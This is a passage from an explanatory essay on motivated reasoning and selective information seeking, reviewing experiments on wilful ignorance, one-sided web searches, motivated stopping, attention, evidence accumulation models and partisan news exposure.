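People may also avoid learning how their choices affect others. Innocenti and Rohde (2025), in *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions*, credit Dana, Weber and Kuang with the idea that people use this ignorance as "moral wiggle room" to justify acting selfishly. In a game that Dana and his co-authors published in 2007, a player chooses between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One pays the player slightly more, but he does not know whether it helps or harms the stranger. He can find out for free before deciding, but some players don't, and take the larger payment.

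A natural explanation for this wilful ignorance is that the player wants to keep thinking of himself as decent. The experimenters varied whether he could remain ignorant, but they had to infer his motive from his behaviour. A player who cares only about money would also ignore the information, because it could not change his decision.

Selfishness does not fully explain wilful ignorance. Vu and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of experiments found that people behave less generously when they can avoid information about the harm than when they receive it automatically. Purely selfish people would take the larger payment even if they were told about the harm, so the option of ignorance would not make them less generous. Some of those who stay ignorant would evidently have acted differently if they had known.

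Some of these people may want an excuse, while others may not bother to click. Experimenters could make the second reason less likely by requiring everyone to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they want to know, with neither answer preselected. If most of the ignorance then disappeared, laziness or inattention would be the better explanation.

Innocenti and Rohde studied a related choice in a large online panel of the German population. Participants in groups of four decided how much of their money to put into a shared project. Contributing benefited the group as a whole only if the project's returns were high. Either way, each person would earn more by keeping the money. Before deciding, participants could get one free report on the returns from either of two sources with opposite biases.

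Each source usually gave the report it was biased towards but could sometimes prove the opposite. The source biased towards high returns always reports "high" when returns are high. When they are low, it reports "low" 40 per cent of the time and "high" the other 60 per cent. A report of "low" from this source therefore proves that returns are low. If high and low returns are equally likely to begin with, a report of "high" raises the probability of high returns only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 per cent. The source biased towards low returns works the opposite way.

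In the experiment, 87 per cent of those offered information took it, and 65 per cent of them chose the source biased towards low returns. Participants whom the researchers classified as selfish were less likely to take any information. When they did, they were more likely than others to choose the source biased towards high returns.

A selfish person may consult a source that usually reports that the project is worth supporting. Innocenti and Rohde suggest that he is hoping for proof that it isn't, which only this source can provide. A generous person may choose the opposite source, hoping for proof that contributing is worthwhile. A preference for a source that usually contradicts someone's view can therefore come from a wish for a particular conclusion, and an observer who recorded only which way each source leaned would infer the opposite motive.

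A simpler explanation for the selfish participants' lower interest in information is that the report was of no use to them if they had already decided to contribute nothing. The researchers measured selfishness from people's contributions and the motives they gave afterwards, so the information may have affected the classification. A check using people's willingness to contribute to environmental protection supported the finding about which source they chose.

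Participants also received the correct probability after each report, so selection neglect could not directly distort their estimates. Innocenti and Rohde still report that beliefs in high returns fell on average because most people chose the source biased towards low returns. But by the martingale property, correct updating leaves the expected belief unchanged whichever source people choose, so their choice alone should not have lowered the average. The average could fall only if high returns occurred less often than the stated odds implied, either by chance or because of how the experimenters set them.

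### Searches that lean without a wish

People can get one-sided information because of how they phrase a question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on subjects such as caffeine, petrol prices and nuclear energy. The researchers measured participants' beliefs and then asked them to write a search term to learn more.

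Most of the search terms were neutral. Depending on the subject, between 9 and 34 per cent leaned in one direction, such as a search for the risks of caffeine but not its benefits. Those leanings tended to match what people already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8 per cent of them said they had searched to confirm their belief, and excluding those people hardly changed the result. People don't always know or admit their motives, but someone who thinks coffee is harmful will naturally type "coffee health risks" even without wanting to confirm that belief.

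Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people a search term, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and asked for their opinion after they had searched Google. On all six subjects, people's opinions differed in the direction of their assigned term, with effects ranging from fairly small for crime rates (0.29) to very large for nuclear energy (1.39). The difference disappeared when Leung and Urminsky assigned different caffeine terms but secretly showed everyone the same results, so the search results had changed people's opinions rather than the wording of the term alone.

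Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 had similar effects for several topics, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The searches could also affect behaviour. In a study of Dutch students, 52 per cent of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 per cent of those who had searched for its risks.

These experiments gave people deliberately slanted search terms, which exaggerates the effect of ordinary searches. In a more realistic study of 751 people, half used their own search terms for caffeine and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point in a person's initial opinion predicted an extra 0.64 points in their final opinion if they used their own terms, and 0.55 points if they used the balanced term. The balanced term weakened this link, but most of it remained, perhaps because people had good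 reasons for their opinions or gave more weight to results that agreed with them.

In a small study, asking people to search again did not help, but it did help to have them consider beforehand how the opposite search term might have affected their views. People who had used opposite terms ended up 0.87 points apart on a seven-point scale with this prompt and 1.67 points apart without it. Like Enke's hint about the hidden numbers, the prompt reduced the error without removing it.

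Changing the results was more reliable because it did not depend on people noticing the problem. In one study, 770 people searched for how age affects thinking. Some saw results for their own search terms, and others saw a mixture of evidence that thinking improves and evidence that it gets worse. The second group ended with a more positive view (3.88 compared with 3.28). In a similar study, a chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives also led to more positive views than one that gave only the most relevant answer.

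People rated the broader results as no less useful or relevant than the narrow ones, so having no use for the other side's information is an unlikely reason for their narrow searches, at least on these subjects. However, the studies do not show that people's new opinions were more accurate, since a balanced set of pages can misrepresent a question on which most of the evidence points one way.

A one-sided search can also lead people away from what they would like to be true. When Leung and Urminsky let people search for the health effects of caffeine, those who saw results for their own terms formed opinions about as negative as those of people who saw results for "caffeine health risks". Many of these people presumably drink coffee and would be glad to hear that it is good for them. They may have been worried, or may have thought of risks first when asked about health.

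Leung and Urminsky did not manipulate what people wanted to believe in any of their studies. They largely chose subjects on which they could expect people to change their minds, and they warn that broader search results may have less effect where people have strong political commitments. Wishes may matter more there, but they are also harder to separate from expectations. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, people in states with more Republican voters were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won". They may have expected Trump to win or wanted him to, and probably most did both.

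## Where people look and when they stop looking

Someone who has chosen a source still has to decide which parts of it to look at and when she has seen enough. A patient might open a balanced web page about her symptoms, read until she reaches a comforting paragraph, and stop there. Researchers can study this selection closely in the laboratory because they can record every piece of information a person sees and what she does next.

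### Waiting for a strip to change colour

Motivated stopping means ending an inquiry sooner when the evidence so far is welcome than when it is not. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published a well-known study of it in 1992. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. Some believed the strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others believed it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

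People for whom an unchanged test strip meant bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. Both behaviors are selective data acquisition, because they create more chances to get a different result. These people also rated the test as less accurate, which is biased evaluation.

In another experiment in the same article, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's summary, quoted in Decision Science News, people kept turning cards for a student they liked, hoping to find something nice to say, but stopped after a few for one they disliked.

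People's expectations could explain the test-strip result even if their wishes played no part. Most people expect to be healthy, so those who thought green meant healthy expected the strip to turn green and had reason to give it more time. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, raise a similar objection to evidence that patients seek second opinions after bad news. Dire diagnoses are usually rare, and patients may doubt them because they are improbable.

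### Drawing balls before a selfish choice

Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, dealt with this problem by telling all participants the starting probabilities and doing the Bayesian arithmetic for them. In 2018, 496 people at a laboratory in Bonn each chose between two options, x and y. One of the options would take €4 from another participant, but the person choosing did not know which. For 250 people, option x paid an extra €1.25. The other 246 were a control group and got nothing extra for either option.

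Everyone knew that x was the harmless option for 7 people in 20, or 35 per cent. Before choosing, they could draw balls from a computerised box of 100, with each ball put back before the next draw. If x was harmless, 60 of the balls were white and 40 were black, and if x was harmful, the numbers were reversed. A white ball was therefore good news for anyone who wanted the €1.25 with a clear conscience. After each draw, the screen showed the correct probability that x was harmless, which rose to 45 per cent after one white ball and fell to 26 per cent after one black ball.

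Participants could draw as many balls as they wanted for free. A hundred draws took about 30 seconds and were enough to make a person almost certain. Some participants had to draw at least one ball, while others could draw none.

The control group matters because the starting probability is uneven. One black ball leaves a person 74 per cent sure that x is harmful, while one white ball leaves her close to even odds, so even someone with nothing to gain might stop sooner after a black ball. In the version that required a first draw, 12 per cent of the control group stopped after a single black ball and 3 per cent after a single white one. The pattern was reversed among people who could earn the €1.25, of whom 7 per cent stopped after a black ball and 21 per cent after a white one.

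Chen and Heese used all the draws to estimate the hazard of stopping, the chance that someone who has kept going so far will stop at the next opportunity. The selfish motive lowered this hazard by 25 per cent when people had seen more bad news than good, and raised it by 15 per cent when they had seen more good news than bad. For example, if 12 in 100 people in the control group would stop at a given point after mostly bad news, about 9 in 100 would stop there with €1.25 at stake.

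The statistical test shows that the motive's effect depended on the news ($p = 0.03$), but it does not test the 15 per cent increase on its own. The estimates also depend on adjusting the basic tendency to stop for gender, cognitive ability and concern for others. Without that adjustment, both effects were smaller and could have been due to chance, though the simpler model failed a check of its assumptions.

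Biased weighting can hardly explain the result, because the computer calculated the probability from the evidence and showed it on the screen. When Chen and Heese later paid people for reporting their beliefs accurately, most gave that probability, and people with a selfish motive strayed from it no more than the control group did, although the motive had changed how long they kept drawing evidence.

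### A clear conscience or a close call

Chen and Heese explain the pattern by people's wish to feel moral. In their model, a person gains utility from the money and from believing that her choice is harmless. After good news, she can take the money with a fairly clear conscience, but another ball might change that. She has little to lose by continuing after bad news, because white balls might let her take the money after all, and more black ones would make her surer that she was right to give it up.

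This is a belief preference, but an outcome preference could produce much the same behaviour if drawing balls is slightly boring. Suppose a woman cares half as much about a stranger's money as about her own, so that the stranger's loss of €4 feels to her like a loss of €2. If $p$ is the probability that x is harmless, she is indifferent between the options when

$$1.25 - 2(1-p) = -2p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.19.$$

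Two black balls bring the probability to 19 per cent. She is then exactly undecided, so another ball would be very useful to her. Someone in the control group who has drawn the same two balls is 81 per cent sure that y is harmless and has much less reason to continue. Two white balls bring the probability to 55 per cent, which makes the decision easy for her but close for someone in the control group. She would therefore stop sooner than the control group after good news and later after bad news, even if she did not care what she believed.

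Chen and Heese tried to make boredom negligible by keeping the draws quick and free. But the control group typically drew only five balls, so something still made people stop well before they were certain. An experimenter could test whether people stop early out of boredom or to protect their conscience by promising to tell everyone afterwards whether they had caused harm. Someone protecting her conscience would gain little by stopping early, since she would learn the truth anyway, but the promise wouldn't change when a bored person stops.

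Some people took the money without a good excuse. Of the 224 people with a selfish motive who drew at least one ball, 37 did so after seeing more bad news than good. In the control group, 4 of 234 chose x after mostly bad news.

The experiment also measures how much ignorance is strategic. When people could skip the box, 15 per cent of those with a selfish motive drew no balls, compared with 7 per cent of the control group. Roughly half of this ignorance was therefore unrelated to the €1.25. Both figures are well below the 40 per cent that the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues reports for experiments offering only full information or none. This may be because drawing a single ball is less of a commitment than getting full information.

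People do not always stop looking after good news. Chen and Heese contrast their findings with a study by Eil and Rao, in which people would pay more to learn how their intelligence or looks ranked against others' when they already thought they ranked highly. No decision depended on that information, so it mattered mainly for how pleasant it would be to hear.

### How stopping early can bring more information

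The chosen option cost somebody €4 in 32 per cent of cases with the selfish motive and in 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.17$). The result does not show that the selfish motive hurt the other participants, though a moderate increase in harm remains possible.

Chen and Heese's explanation depends on people being satisficers, who stop looking for information when they are sure enough. Suppose a woman with no money at stake is content once she is 80 per cent sure that her choice is harmless. She stops when the probability that option x is harmless reaches 80 or 20 per cent, and she harms the other person one time in five.

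Now offer her money for choosing x. She becomes less demanding about good news and takes the money once she is 75 per cent sure. But she no longer gives up on x at 20 per cent, and keeps drawing until she either recovers to 75 per cent or becomes almost certain that x is harmful. Correct updating keeps her average final belief at the original 35 per cent, so she reaches 75 per cent with probability 0.35/0.75, or about 47 per cent. When she does, she is wrong a quarter of the time:

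$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \approx \frac{0.35}{0.75} \times 0.25 \approx 0.12.$$

Her chance of harming someone has fallen from 20 per cent to 12, because the information she gains by persisting after bad news outweighs what she loses by stopping early after good news. But in this example, she does more harm than before if the money tempts her to take it when she is less than about 64 per cent sure that doing so is harmless. A person who cares too little about others to need an excuse also does more harm, since she takes the money whatever the balls show.

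To see whether something like this happened in Bonn, Chen and Heese simulated people who stopped gathering information at the same beliefs as the control group, but then chose as people with a selfish motive did at those beliefs. The simulated people caused harm in 38 per cent of cases. By this estimate, the temptation of money alone raised harm from 27 to 38 per cent, and the change in how people gathered information lowered it to 32.

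The simulation may exaggerate the benefit. People with a selfish motive who stop at a middling belief have often stopped because they have decided to take the money, so their choices don't reliably show what others would do at the same belief. There is no clear evidence that the selfish motive led people to draw more balls. The median was six, compared with five in the control group, and that difference could also be due to chance.

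### Looking at the favourite

In the Bonn study, people could decide only when to stop, because every draw came from the same box. In *Approach-Induced Biases in Human Information Sampling*, Hunt, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) also let people choose where to look. They collected more than three million decisions from 32,445 people who played a card game on their phones.

The game had two rows of two face-down cards, numbered from 1 to 10. Players had to pick the row whose cards had the larger product in one version and the smaller product in another. They saw one card for free and could pay 10, 15 and then 20 points to turn over the others. A correct guess won 60 points and a wrong one lost 50.

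Suppose the player has seen a 7 in the top row and a 3 in the bottom row. The top product could be anything from 7 to 70, and the bottom one from 3 to 30. A second card from the top row is therefore usually more informative, whether she is looking for the larger product or the smaller one. Players looking for the larger product tended to turn over a card in the row with the higher number. But those looking for the smaller product tended to choose the row with the lower number, paying for a less informative card in the row they already favoured.

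Hunt and colleagues call this "sampling the favorite". The change of goal shifted the choice of row by an average of about 29 percentage points when the visible cards differed by four or more, and by about 15 points when they differed by less. The shift was about as large in a version that used sums, where cards from either row were equally informative.

Players also tended to stop sooner when the first card favoured its own row. If the card is a 2, there is a 76 per cent chance that the other row has the larger product. Guessing at once is then worth 34 points on average, and paying for another card in the same row about 29, whether the player wants the row with the larger product or the smaller. Yet for any given card, players were about 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to guess at once when it was a reason to choose its row than when it was a reason to reject that row. They were also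 slightly less likely to choose a row after declining to look at it.

Hunt and colleagues relate these habits to Pavlovian approach, the tendency of many animals to move towards whatever they associate with reward. Players who showed a stronger approach tendency in a separate gambling game generally showed more bias in the card game, though not on every measure. The three habits were only weakly correlated with one another (0.06 to 0.21), so a single cause probably explains little of the variation between players.

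These players wanted points and did not care which row won, so this is closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning. But the pull came from the prospect of reward, as one would expect from Byrnes's account of valence.

### Looking again at a choice already made

People continue to look more at one option after they have chosen it. Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, briefly showed people two patches of dots and asked which had more. People rated their confidence and then had four seconds to look at the patches again, one at a time, before giving a final answer. Comparing two numbers requires knowing both, but the 28 people in the analysis spent longer on the patch they had chosen. The imbalance was larger when they were more confident, and the larger it was, the less likely they were to change their minds.

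Kaanders and colleagues propose that people treat their own first choice as new evidence, even though it was based on dots they had already seen. Counting the same evidence twice makes them too confident in the patch they picked, so they look at it more and are more likely to stick with it. This would be a feedback loop like the manager's, but one that happens within a few seconds and without the person wanting either patch to win.

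A second experiment, with 18 people in the analysis, tested whether unequal viewing kept people from changing their minds. In one session, people looked wherever they liked. In the other, the experimenters fixed the viewing times, and on two thirds of the trials they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. Looking longer at the chosen patch again went with fewer changes of mind when people controlled their own viewing, but the extra time had no detectable effect when the experimenters controlled it.

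Kaanders and colleagues conclude that a skewed sample influences people only when they have gathered it themselves. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which people look longer at a patch because they are already inclined to choose it again. In that case, forcing someone to look would have no effect. Kaanders and colleagues reject this explanation because, they say, viewing time was related to final confidence only in their first experiment, but they report a clear relationship in both experiments in their results section. Later in 2022, they published a correction because they had standardised some of the viewing times wrongly. The main findings did not change.

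Despite the null result, one-sided data can change people's opinions even when somebody else selects the data, as Leung and Urminsky showed by assigning people slanted search terms. A page about the dangers of caffeine contains mostly evidence against it, whereas looking longer at a patch of dots only makes the count more accurate, and the count may turn out lower than the person hoped. The dot experiment is therefore better evidence that people look selectively than that they select favourable evidence.

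### A head start or a faster count

Both the stopping of an inquiry and the weighing of its evidence can make people reach a welcome answer quickly. To tell such influences apart, psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a running total of evidence that wanders up and down until it hits one of two thresholds. Each threshold corresponds to an answer. In its simplest form, the total at time $t$ is

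$$x(t) = x_0 + v\,t + \text{noise},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting point and $v$, the drift rate, is the average speed at which evidence pushes the total towards one answer. The distance between the thresholds reflects how cautious the person is. A further quantity covers the time taken by everything else, such as pressing the button.

Suppose someone watches televisions and telephones go by and has to decide which the factory mainly makes. She adds 1 for each television, subtracts 1 for each telephone, and answers when the total reaches +5 or −5. If she hopes it is a television factory, she might start at +1 instead of 0, or she might start at 0 but count each television as 1.2. After five televisions and five telephones, her total is +1 either way. After 15 of each, it is still +1 if she started at +1, but +3 if she counted each television as 1.2.

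Researchers cannot see a person's running total of evidence, but they can infer the likely bias from the person's answers and response times. A head start for one answer matters most when people respond quickly, and evidence can correct it over time. A biased drift rate also affects slow answers, and more evidence may make the error worse.

Gesiarz and colleagues had 84 people play this factory game online. In each of 80 rounds, 60 per cent of the objects on average matched the factory, and people could answer whenever they liked. They earned points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones. Each person had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points for visiting that kind and lost points for visiting the other, whatever they answered. The investment therefore gave them a reason to hope they were in that kind of factory, but no reason to answer that they were. This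 rules out the close-call explanation that might apply to Chen and Heese's results.

People still leaned towards the answer they hoped for. They mistook 31 per cent of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones and 25 per cent of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also saw fewer objects before giving the welcome answer, and a smaller share of those objects had to support it.

The model that fitted best included both kinds of bias. The average starting point was 0.512, a small head start over the neutral 0.5, and 62 per cent of people started above neutral. The bias in drift rate was more common, appearing in 87 per cent. Gesiarz and colleagues found the same pattern in a second group of 92 people.

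Stopping early is selection in the sense that people saw fewer objects when the answer was welcome. In the model, however, it results from the head start and the biased drift rate, and neither requires a deliberate choice to stop on good news. Gesiarz and colleagues interpret the drift bias as extra weight on welcome evidence, but they also suggest that people may have paid more attention to the objects they hoped for or remembered them longer. Someone who watches the belt more closely whenever a television appears is selecting what to take in, but in the model this looks the same as counting each television as 1.2.

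In the same year, a Stanford-led team applied the model to what people see. Thirty people in a brain scanner looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, and earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on the answer. The participant won 40 cents if the teammate was right or the opponent was wrong, and otherwise lost 40 cents, regardless of what the participant reported seeing.

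Participants tended to report whatever would win them the bet. When an opponent bet on "face", they hoped for a scene and were more likely to report one, so having just read the word "face" cannot fully explain the effect. The best model again included both a head start and a biased drift rate. The size of a person's head start correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, before the picture appeared. The drift bias correlated with activity in visual areas that respond differently to faces and scenes. This suggests that wishes affected how people took in evidence as well as how ready they were to give an answer, but the activity in visual areas could also result from where people directed their attention.

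### Eyes that follow the money

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, doubt that a change in drift rate shows a change in perception. They point out that a growing inclination to give one answer can look the same in the model, and that rewards also change the drift rate when people choose movements without judging what they see. Consistent with this, *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* reports that people can strategically alter how they accumulate evidence.

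Wolf and colleagues used eye movements to measure perception without relying on what people said. When someone follows a moving dot, the speed of her eyes reflects how fast she sees it moving. The researchers asked 20 people to follow two dots in turn and say which was faster. Half could earn 10 cents for correctly answering "the first" but only 1 cent for correctly answering "the second", and the rewards were reversed for the rest. The rewards changed people's answers but not their eye movements, so people apparently saw the same speeds regardless of the rewards but reported them differently.

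However, the rewards in this experiment depended on the answer. Someone who cannot tell which dot was faster should give the 10-cent answer unless she thinks it has less than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. People may have been making a sensible bet. If so, their answers are little evidence of whether they would see what they wish for when their answer cannot affect the prize, as in the factory game.

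Their other experiments bear more directly on selection. In one, 60 people looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two locations, one of which usually offered more valuable digits. The prospect of more points affected where people looked, which explained why they detected digits better at one location than at the other. Other experiments used ambiguous pictures, including one that can look like a seal or a donkey, and blends of faces and houses. Wolf and colleagues recorded where people looked when they saw each version, then tested whether making them look at those places changed what they saw. They conclude that wishes influence what people see in such pictures by influencing where they look.

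If they are right, some of what appears as biased weighting in the drift-diffusion model may begin with where people look. A person who hopes for a face may look at the part of the picture where the face is clearest, and then judge fairly what she sees there. Repeating the Stanford experiment with pictures shown too briefly for people to move their eyes would mostly prevent this. Any drift bias that remained would have to come from shifts of attention without eye movements, from biased weighting, or from a growing readiness to give the hoped-for answer.

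## How much of motivated cognition selection explains

People favor what they hope to find when they choose sources, decide when to stop searching, and even choose where to look. This biases their beliefs only if the one-sided information changes what they think. If selection is the main cause of motivated reasoning, most of the bias should disappear when everyone gets the same evidence.

### A month of CNN

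The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether different information changes the beliefs of regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American television channel. In September 2020, two months before the presidential election, they paid some of these viewers to watch the rival channel CNN for four weeks. They describe the method in Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview for the research network EGAP.

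Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC. People in these households named up to seven evening hours when they would be willing to watch CNN, and Broockman and Kalla randomly chose some of them to be paid $15 an hour to do so. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that 304 people were in the paid group and 459 in the unpaid group. Viewers got the money only if they could answer questions about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 out of 15 correctly.

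The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, about 23 hours in all, according to Lempinen's university press report *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022). Participants had previously watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports that 92 per cent of them identified as Republicans.

The two channels largely covered different events. CNN concentrated on the pandemic and President Trump's handling of it, while Fox concentrated on racial protests and said little about Trump's mistakes. CNN's coverage also had gaps, such as Trump's part in getting Israel to normalise relations with Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

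Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers were less likely than the unpaid ones to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They were also less likely to think that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies. They rated Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100. But the experiment had no visible effect on how people voted, and it barely changed their views on policing, climate change and race.

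Broockman and Kalla had thought this audience might reject everything CNN reported, since Trump had been attacking the channel's credibility for years. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version published in 2025, presents the result as evidence against simple theories of motivated reasoning, which predict that unwelcome news will harden people's views. The viewers may still have discounted much of what they heard. To find out how much, an experimenter could show the same 23 hours of coverage to people with no strong feelings about Trump and compare how much each group's views changed.

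The paid viewers also became more likely to disagree, by 0.20 standard deviations, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. People who watch only Fox have little chance of noticing such omissions, because they don't see the stories it leaves out.

The viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment did not come to like CNN any better, however. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that partisans judge the other side's outlets by inaccurate stereotypes because they rarely encounter them, and that exposure can improve their opinion. This would be a hot stove effect, like the diner's undeserved low opinion of a restaurant she no longer visits. A month of watching CNN was apparently not enough to correct the viewers' opinion of it, or else that opinion was not based on a lack of experience.

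The researchers paid people to watch CNN but did not explicitly tell them to give up Fox, according to their statement quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction. Some viewers may have recorded Fox to watch later. The effects therefore combine seeing more CNN and seeing less Fox, in unknown proportions.

Two months later, most of the viewers had stopped watching CNN and their opinions had almost completely returned to what they were before. This is what the loop predicts if a belief depends on a continuing supply of favourable data. But the viewers may also have forgotten what they had learned, and the election took place in the meantime.

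A more accurate view of the complaints should lead the manager to open more of them. The Fox viewers had learned that their channel left things out, yet most went back to it once nobody paid them to watch the other one. Their beliefs about the channel evidently had little influence on whether they watched it, compared with habit or enjoyment.

### Three months of a different Facebook feed

A much larger experiment the same autumn found no change in beliefs. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 American adults who had agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages further down the feeds of about half of them. Researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, worked on the study, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

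Like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of what people saw in the control group and 36.2 per cent in the treatment group. After the election, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight outcomes, which included hostility towards the other party, the extremity of people's views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as people who had seen mostly like-minded posts beforehand, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

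Much of the contrast with the Fox experiment probably arises because the political information people saw changed so little. A typical day's feed contained 267 posts in the control group, 143 of them from like-minded sources, and 255 posts in the treatment group, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent of the feed, or about 16 more a day. For the median Facebook user, about 7 per cent of posts concern politics. If that was also true of these 16, people saw roughly one extra political post a day from the other side, compared with 50 minutes a day of CNN in the Fox experiment.

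Facebook's change was like taking away some of the manager's letters of praise and replacing them mostly with letters about something else, from which she would learn little about the complaints. People also had other sources of news, and their reported use of like-minded outlets outside Facebook did not change.

The CNN viewers had to pay attention to pass the quizzes, but Facebook users could still select from their altered feeds by scrolling past whatever they disliked. When people in the altered group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than people in the control group to react to it or comment on it. They were less likely to do so with a post from the other side.

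The two studies also measured somewhat different things. Broockman and Kalla asked many questions about events that one channel had covered and the other had not, whereas Nyhan and colleagues mostly measured general attitudes. Those attitudes barely changed in the Fox experiment either. However, both studies asked about election fraud, and only the Fox viewers changed their minds about it.

Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is difficult during a heated election, and that reducing one-sided material may not undo the effects of years of exposure. They did not test an increase, for ethical reasons. Their result is good evidence that a modest change to one source among many has little effect over three months, but weaker evidence about people who get most of their political information from a single channel.

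### The same evidence for everyone

Fox and CNN viewers hear different facts, so neither experiment shows whether people with opposite wishes weigh the same fact differently. Economists have studied this by giving people hints about their own abilities. In a typical design, someone takes an intelligence test and estimates the chance that she scored in the top half. She then receives a hint that is right more often than wrong and estimates the chance again. The experimenter supplies the hint, so the test-taker can't choose her source.

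A simple way to describe her response uses the logarithm of the odds. If $p$ is her belief before the hint, $p'$ her belief afterwards and $L$ the likelihood ratio of the hint, then

$$\log \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \beta \log L,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight she gives the hint. A Bayesian has a weight of 1 for good and bad hints alike. Many people have a weight below 1 for both, which makes them slow to change their minds but does not favour either answer. Asymmetric updating means that the weight is larger for good hints than for bad ones.

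Suppose a woman starts at even odds that she is clever and receives hints that are right two times in three. A good hint should double her odds and a bad one should halve them, but she gives full weight to good hints and half weight to bad ones. After one of each, her odds are $2 \times 2^{-0.5} \approx 1.4$ to 1, a probability of 59 per cent. After ten of each, they are $2^{10} \times 2^{-5} = 32$ to 1, or 97 per cent, even though the evidence is perfectly balanced.

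Experiments disagree about whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022), in *Protecting the ego*, sort eleven of them by result. Eil and Rao, Möbius and colleagues, and Charness and Dave found that people responded more to good news. Five studies found no difference. Coutts, Ertac and Kuhnen each found that people responded more to bad news.

Counting studies this way ignores each study's size and precision, and it does not show that the true effect is zero. People also make large errors when updating on matters they have no feelings about, which can hide a modest effect of desire. But if desire strongly distorted how people weigh every piece of evidence, three studies would be unlikely to have found the opposite.

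Exley and Kessler, whose experiment Castagnetti and Schmacker also describe, gave people signals that contained no information. People still changed their beliefs, but only when the signals were positive and concerned something that mattered to their self-image. Selection cannot explain this, at least if it means choosing which signals to receive.

### Forgetting bad feedback

Most updating experiments measure people's beliefs soon after feedback, so they may miss distortion that occurs later. Castagnetti and Schmacker report that Zimmermann (2020) and Chew and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to forget negative feedback on an intelligence test than positive feedback.

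Suppose the woman with the hints gets three good ones and three bad ones and weighs them all correctly. She ends where she started, at even odds, and a researcher who tested her that day would find no bias. Some weeks later she remembers all three good hints but only one of the bad ones. If she recalculates her odds from what she remembers, she gets $2^3 \times 2^{-1} = 4$ to 1, and is 80 per cent sure that she was in the top half.

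Salow's argument that nobody can plan to bias her own beliefs applies only to people who keep track of their evidence, so it doesn't rule out this kind of forgetting. The effect resembles that of selective reading, because the person reasons correctly from a one-sided sample. The cause may also be the same. On Byrnes's account, people tend to drop thoughts about bad results, and a person who rarely thinks about a result has less practice recalling it. Testing this would require measuring how often people think about their feedback in the intervening weeks.

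### Choosing feedback that is easy to misread

Castagnetti and Schmacker measured selection and evaluation in the same people. They give the example of a student choosing between two supervisors who both clearly praise good work. When work is poor, one says so clearly and the other says nothing. The silence is just as informative, provided the student remembers what it means.

In the experiment, everyone spent ten minutes on a 20-puzzle intelligence test. One group then judged whether they had scored in the top half. A control group instead saw a number between 1 and 100 and judged whether it was in the top half of a set of four, with the other three numbers hidden. An accurate belief improved everyone's chance of winning £6.

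According to Castagnetti and Schmacker's (2020) working paper, also called *Protecting the Ego*, each person received three balls as feedback, which the computer drew from one of two urns depending on whether the person was in the top or the bottom half. Some people first made five choices between pairs of feedback schemes, and others were assigned one. Bad news was a red sign reading "You are in the bottom half" in some schemes and a grey sign with only three dots in others, although the instructions made clear what a grey sign implied.

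People learning about their own intelligence were 26.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose feedback that made bad news less conspicuous, and 13.5 points more likely to choose less informative feedback. Castagnetti and Schmacker classed 89.3 per cent of the control group as consistently seeking the most information, compared with 65.5 per cent of those learning about their intelligence.

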